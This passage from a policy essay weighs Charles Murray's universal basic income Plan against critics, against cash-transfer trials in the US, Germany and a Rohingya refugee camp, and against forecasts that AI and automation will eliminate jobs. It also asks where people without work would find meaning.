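Murray's Plan fits the wage explanation better than it fits his own, which blames norms. On his 2016 figures, a full-time job at $7.50 an hour pays $15,000, and the grant raises that to $25,000. This would make a low-paid job worth having and the man who holds it a better prospect as a husband. If norms are the problem, it is much harder to see why men who turned down wages in a boom would go back to work once the government started sending them money.

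Conservatives have made this point in several ways. *How a universal income could discourage meaningful work*, published in Religion & Liberty Online by the Acton Institute, a think tank that defends free markets on religious grounds, quotes Murray's praise of industriousness against him and argues that separating income from useful work would speed its decline. *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (Corinth and Joshua Bandoch, November 2026) recommends work incentives, training and apprenticeships instead of a basic income.

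A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books makes a more basic objection, that Murray has forgotten Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's remark that culture, more than politics, decides whether a society succeeds. The reviewer argues that new incentives will not quickly change habits that took decades to form, and prefers the approach Lawrence Mead described in Wisconsin, where welfare officials moved thousands of recipients into jobs by requiring work and helping them find it. But that approach requires a benefit the state can withhold, and a man who lives off his girlfriend may not be receiving one.

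Caplan defends the half of the Plan that abolishes welfare. He thinks abolition would make it harder for lazy men to sponge off women and would push some of them into low-wage jobs. As more men worked, idleness would look less normal. Policy can therefore change norms, as Murray had argued for decades before 2012. This is probably the best way to reconcile the Plan with *Coming Apart*. Relatives and girlfriends enforce norms, and Murray wants to give them a reason to make demands of men and to make men able to meet those demands.

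But the Plan also gives every man a check, which undercuts the stigma Murray asked for in 2012. Neighbors will find it harder to look down on a man for living off the state when they all receive the same deposit by right.

In his PBS interview, Murray raised the objection that people would surf their lives away, answered "so what?" and said that dropping out of the workforce was already a huge problem. He argued that the grant would not make the problem worse and would probably reduce it, because people would see that some work plus the grant could buy a middle-class life. He was more careful in a later statement quoted by Religion & Liberty Online, saying the question was whether a basic income would make idleness "significantly worse." Experiments can help to answer that.

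### What recent trials found

The most informative American trial comes from OpenResearch, a nonprofit. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports on 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois who were randomly assigned to receive $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and a control group of 2,000 who received $50 a month. The recipients were 21 to 40 years old, according to a companion paper, *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). Pathways to Work, a federal review of employment research, reports that 58 percent of the sample had jobs, 57 percent were parents and 32 percent had a disability. At $12,000 a year, the payment was slightly more than the $10,000 in spending money that Murray proposed in 2016, though inflation had made each dollar worth less.

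People who got the money worked less. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients' income from other sources fell by about $2,000 a year compared with the control group, roughly a sixth of what they received. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi 2026) puts the drop in work at 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week. That is modest and far from a mass exit, but it is an average, so it could reflect everyone working slightly less or about three people in a hundred giving up full-time jobs. Murray predicts mostly small reductions in hours, while the study found some of both.

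The result also shows the limits of his payback point. Recipients kept the full $1,000 however much they earned, yet they still worked less. They seem to have used the money partly to buy free time, as Murray expects wives to do.

Fewer hours would not trouble Murray if people spent the time on something they valued, such as raising children or learning a trade. But Vivalt and colleagues conclude that other productive activities do not appear to have made up for the lost work, and leisure grew most. They asked detailed questions about working conditions and found no improvement in job quality, with estimates precise enough to rule out even small gains. They found no significant effect on degrees, though younger recipients may have pursued more formal education, which fits Murray's hopes for 21-year-olds. Recipients also reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference then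 disappeared, and Murray defines happiness as something that lasts.

Murray could fairly say that three years is too short. The saver he describes would only just be ready to visit the bank when the payments stopped. The trial also left health insurance and government programs as they were, so it could not test his point about portable benefits. But a short trial may make the Plan look better than it is, because a sensible person would keep a job he will need when the payments end and might leave it if they were permanent.

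Employment results look better in other American pilots. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, covers 122 of them. In the 30 randomized trials with published results on employment, the share of people with jobs rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. However, only four of those trials paid 500 people or more, and the results of small trials can easily be too high or too low by chance. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) goes further and concludes that cash strengthens employment. But the Economic Security Project is an advocacy group, and its report combines randomized trials with weaker studies and participants' own accounts, so the OpenResearch result deserves more weight.

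The best evidence for Murray's view of vocation comes from Germany, where the nonprofit Mein Grundeinkommen gave a little over 100 people €1,200 a month for three years. Researchers led by the German Institute for Economic Research compared them with nearly 1,600 others. Results published in April 2025 showed no withdrawal from work, with both groups averaging about 40 hours a week. Recipients were more likely to change jobs or enroll in further education, and they were more satisfied with their working lives. This is close to what Murray's chapter predicts. Germany's public health insurance, which people keep when they leave a job, may partly explain why the results differ from OpenResearch's. However, the group was small, and everyone in it lived alone and had an income of at least €1,100 a month before the payments began. The study therefore covered people like Murray's restless employee,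 but not Fishtown men with no earnings of their own.

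## Meaning in a future with little paid work

In 2006 Murray offered the Plan mainly as a way to revive civil society. By 2016 he had another reason, because he thought many jobs were about to disappear. His June *Wall Street Journal* essay, quoted in Afflictor's *It Represents Our Best Hope To Revitalize American Civil Society*, warned of "a coming labor market unlike any in human history." This made his account of a good life more important to the argument. The man who lived off his grant and surfed had chosen to do so, but if machines take the jobs, people who would rather work will also have to find meaning without a job.

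### Murray's forecasts

On Conversations with Bill Kristol, taped in August 2016, Murray predicted a "massive hollowing out" of middle-class as well as working-class jobs over the next 10 to 15 years. His first example was his old travel agent, who had made a good living by researching alternatives and using her judgment. He stopped calling her around 2003, when Expedia and the airline websites became good enough. His second example was a Google program that had just beaten one of the world's leading players at the board game Go, about ten years sooner than people expected. It had studied past games and then played millions more by itself. He thought the same method would work for medical diagnosis and many other jobs that depend on a limited range of difficult judgments.

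In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, the labor economist David Autor explains that earlier software could do only what a programmer could write down as rules. AI learns from examples, so it can also do work that people do well without being able to say how.

Murray also predicted that the four million or so people who drove cars and trucks would probably be out of work within ten years. In October 2016 he told a Cato Institute audience that jobs programs and retraining would not solve the problem, and his remarks to Kristol suggest why. He thought people with an IQ of 135 or more would do very well, and that families would still want a conscientious person to look after their children and aging parents, however good the robots were. Training can't do much about IQ and may not do much about temperament. Murray believes women are on average more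 nurturing and conscientious than men, which would leave working-class men at the bottom again.

The ten years are now up. Mosley (2026), in *AI and the Jobless Future*, writes that driverless taxis are taking to the streets of many cities, so Murray was about right on when the vehicles would arrive. But his date for the job losses looks too early, because taxis in some cities are a long way from eliminating four million jobs, and his figure included truck drivers as well. Four million jobs is about 2.5 percent of the American workforce, which Autor puts at 155 to 160 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by 3.1 percent over ten years, down from 13 percent in the previous decade, according to a March 2026 Atlantic article reposted by Kritik Bakis as *America Isn't Ready For What AI Will Do To Jobs*.

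Murray's white-collar forecast has up to five years left to come true, and more people share it now than in 2016. According to RealClearBooks' *Work Will Always Matter*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Early attempts to replace office workers with AI had mixed results. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of about 700 customer service agents, then began rehiring people the next year to improve quality (Lazarus 2026, *The Big Drift*). AI has become much more capable since then.

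Conservative critics mostly doubt that jobs will run out. In *Why Universal Basic Income Is Still a Bad Idea*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Richards (2026) points out that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from about 41 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent now, without permanent mass unemployment. *The End of Work?* (2026), published by Murray's think tank, AEI, adds that roughly 60 percent of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

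Murray had heard this argument many times. He replied that cars put carriage drivers out of work but created jobs for drivers and mechanics, whereas he found it hard to see what jobs a driverless truck would create. Richards would call this a failure of imagination, and it partly is. But the new occupations of the last century went to people because no machine could do them. If AI can learn new tasks as they appear, history is a weaker guide than the critics suppose. AEI argues more convincingly that customers will sometimes pay extra for a human being, as they do for live music. Murray said something similar about nannies. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) thinks AI could destroy some jobs, gradually change others and create new ones at the same time, and that governments should start preparing before the outcome is clear.

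Murray does not appear to have discussed AI and the grant since 2024, so his case on AI still rests on what he said in 2016. In 2025 he discussed American politics and culture with Razib Khan in *Charles Murray*, and he has talked to the Hoover Institution about his gradual turn toward Christianity.

### Unpaid work

Murray argues that a job was never the only source of meaning. He told the Cato audience that people could live satisfying lives with some paid work, though not necessarily 40 hours a week. He also said that civil society has many needs that nobody is paid to meet, and compared them to bridges that need repair. The grant would be "in effect subsidizing that kind of work," because more people could afford to do it.

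Murray's example was his wife, Catherine, who has a doctorate from Yale. She could get a job, he said, but she is busy all day with half a dozen organizations that pay her nothing. He asked his listeners to imagine millions of people who now have paid jobs doing the same, and predicted that they would not be "sitting around the house watching TV and playing videogames."

Catherine Murray already does this work without a grant, so her example can't show what the grant would change. Her household can evidently manage without her earning anything, and organizations can readily use someone with her education. A man who has lost a warehouse job would get $10,000 a year, but probably nobody would invite him to join a board. He could still do plenty of useful work that needs no degree, such as coaching a team, repairing a neighbor's porch or sitting with somebody who is dying. But people often start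 doing such things because someone they know asks them, and Charles Murray himself thinks that trust and family ties have decayed badly in the places where this man is likely to live.

It also matters that she could get a job if she wanted one. *The End of Work?* describes a hypothetical future in which AI creates so much wealth that some people choose part-time jobs and others take only work they find meaningful. Her situation is fairly close to that, but a driver whom nobody will hire is in a different position, even if they both spend Tuesday morning at the same food bank.

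### How people without jobs spend their days

Some of the evidence supports Murray. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), adults living with a child under six spent 3.3 hours a day looking after children if they had no job and 1.7 hours if they had one. Some of those without jobs had presumably given up work to do this, which is the kind of choice Murray wants to make easier.

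Young men are a harder case. O'Rourke (2026), in *How NEETs spend their time*, used the same survey for 2021 to 2024 to study Americans aged 16 to 24 who were not working, studying or training. The men had 7.8 hours of leisure a day and the women 5.5, and video games accounted for much of the difference. The men spent 1.9 hours a day on housework, errands and caring for others, and the women 3.5. The men were also alone for 7.8 waking hours a day, compared with 5.6 for other young men and 4.6 for the women.

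Older men without jobs live in much the same way. The economist Alan Krueger, quoted in a 2018 report by Congress's Joint Economic Committee, found that inactive men of prime working age spent nearly 30 percent of their time alone, compared with 18 percent for employed men. In *Demographics and Despair*, Nicholas Eberstadt discussed his book *Men Without Work* and said that men who neither work nor study spend around 2,000 hours a year looking at screens, about as many hours as a full-time job. They reported doing very little for charity, civic groups or their own households.

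These figures don't refute Murray outright. Some men are out of work because they are ill or depressed, and he was predicting what people who now hold jobs, and have a worker's habits and acquaintances, would do. But leisure also grew more than any other use of time in the randomized OpenResearch trial, where more than half of the participants had jobs.

Video games have also become more attractive since Murray first proposed the Plan. The Institute for Family Studies' *Out of Work and On the Dole* cites research by Mark Aguiar and colleagues suggesting that screen time can account for nearly half of the fall in working hours among men in their twenties from 2004 to 2017. The World Economic Forum's *Young American men are choosing video games over work in staggering numbers* (2017) says that young men without jobs reported being happier than before, although 67 percent of them lived with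 a parent or close relative. Murray would deny that this is happiness, because he defines happiness as satisfaction that is justified.

### A job compared with the same money

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) separates the effect of having no job from the effect of having no money, which time diaries can't do. It reports an experiment with 745 adult Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where they have no legal right to work. The researchers randomly assigned camp blocks to three groups. One group got a job for two months. About three days a week, the workers walked around their block four times a day and marked on picture sheets what their neighbors were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day and paid an average of 450 taka ($5.30) a week. Another group got the same 450 taka just for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and a control group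 got 50 taka for the survey.

The job did much more good than cash alone. Hussam and colleagues measured well-being with an index that included depression, stress and self-worth. It rose by 0.21 units among the workers but only 0.06 among those who got just the cash, too little to distinguish from no effect. Workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group. They also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, although the job required no mathematical skill. Life satisfaction, however, rose clearly in both groups.

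When the two months ended, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week of work. About two-thirds were willing to do it for no pay. More than half of all the workers still chose the unpaid work over a short survey that paid 200 taka, about as much as the average refugee had in savings.

The refugees' willingness to work without pay supports Murray's view that people value useful work for itself. But they had already done the job for pay for eight weeks, and the experiment had no group that worked unpaid from the beginning. The job also likely helped because workers came to feel more valuable to their families, which is less encouraging for Murray. Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that the job's social side or its usefulness to the community mattered. Women ranked themselves higher in their families with either the job or the cash alone. Men ranked themselves higher with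 the job but lower with the cash alone, perhaps because their families expect them to be breadwinners and a handout reminds them that they are not. If the same is true of American men, a man who volunteers at a food bank could help his town and still feel like a burden to his family.

Results from a refugee camp may not apply to Fishtown. The participants had fled ethnic cleansing, and 78 percent screened as depressed when the study began. The job was light, public and part-time, and Hussam and colleagues warn against assuming that other jobs in other places would have the same effect. The cash also went to only five households in a block, whereas every adult would receive the Plan's grant, so the grant might feel less like a handout. But being out of work was normal in the camp, and in that respect it resembles the future Murray describes more closely than American trials do. People there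 still gained a great deal from having a job, though the scarcity of jobs may have made them value it more.

### Income, status, routine and being needed

Lazarus writes that work keeps many people occupied, gives their days structure and anchors their identity. Someone who loses a job can therefore lose much besides pay, and the Plan would replace some of these things better than others.

Income is the easiest loss to replace, but Murray means his grant to top up a low-paid job. If automation eliminates the job, a person has only $10,000 to spend. A much larger grant would solve this, and Mureithi reports that Elon Musk has argued for a government-paid "Universal High Income". But people with a high income would not need to pool their grants, and Murray counts on that need to bring people together.

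Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, thinks rich countries already know how to replace lost income. He writes that Americans move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year, and that governments can support them with unemployment benefits, child allowances and public health care. Murray would abolish many of these programs. Bruenig's editor, John Thomason, introduced the essay by noting that most Americans don't have a job at any given time, since the population includes children, old people and full-time caregivers. This is a reminder that a life without a job need not be empty, but a healthy man of 40 usually lacks the accepted reason for not working that a retired woman has. Bruenig limits his claim to the distribution of income and wealth, and says AI's other effects, such as artificial companions displacing real ones, will need their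 own solutions.

Status is much harder to replace. "You cannot give someone back their injured self-esteem by writing them a check," Autor told Mounk. He was talking about factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports, not about a basic income. The United States lost about four million manufacturing jobs in seven years, partly because of that competition, and many of the workers could not find comparable jobs nearby. Autor cites research by the economist Amy Finkelstein that links manufacturing job losses in that period to higher death rates among non-elderly men. He thinks people would much rather have jobs that pay well than compensation for losing them. Bruenig cites a poll in which 54 percent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating good jobs, and 17 percent favored direct income support.

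Murray relies on family and neighbors, rather than the basic income itself, to restore a man's standing, and a church or club can give him a position people respect. But Autor says the lost factory jobs had supported a certain kind of family, so losing them also damaged one of the institutions Murray is counting on. Autor also blames the speed of the change. A labor market can absorb a change over ten years that it couldn't absorb overnight, and the same is probably true of churches and families.

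Richards agrees with Murray that meaning comes largely from family, faith and community, and says Murray's plan "may be the best" version of a basic income. He still opposes it because he expects Washington to add the grant to existing programs, and he thinks free money would make idleness more tempting and more harmful, especially for someone struggling with addiction. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* similarly objects that such a grant would support people who already don't work and are unusually prone to drug use and crime. Richards would rather encourage retraining, entrepreneurship and respect for all honest work. That is reasonable advice if he is right that jobs will be available, but it offers little to people who can't get hired.

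Civil society can supply routine fairly easily, through choir practice or a regular shift at a shelter. Routine may also matter less than people suppose. Hussam and colleagues gave some workers in their study a calendar showing every workday in advance and found that it made no difference to their well-being. However, a calendar is a weak test of what a regular job does for someone.

The strongest part of Murray's case is his claim that people would be needed. If the agencies closed, aging parents and troubled brothers would depend on their relatives for help. Some of that help would replace paid jobs, because caring for old people is among the work Murray expects machines to leave to humans. Much of it would probably fall to women, who already do more of the caring. The young man who spends eight hours a day alone would first have to become someone his family could rely on. They could ask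 him for rent because he gets a monthly check, but it is less clear that they would trust him to look after his grandmother.
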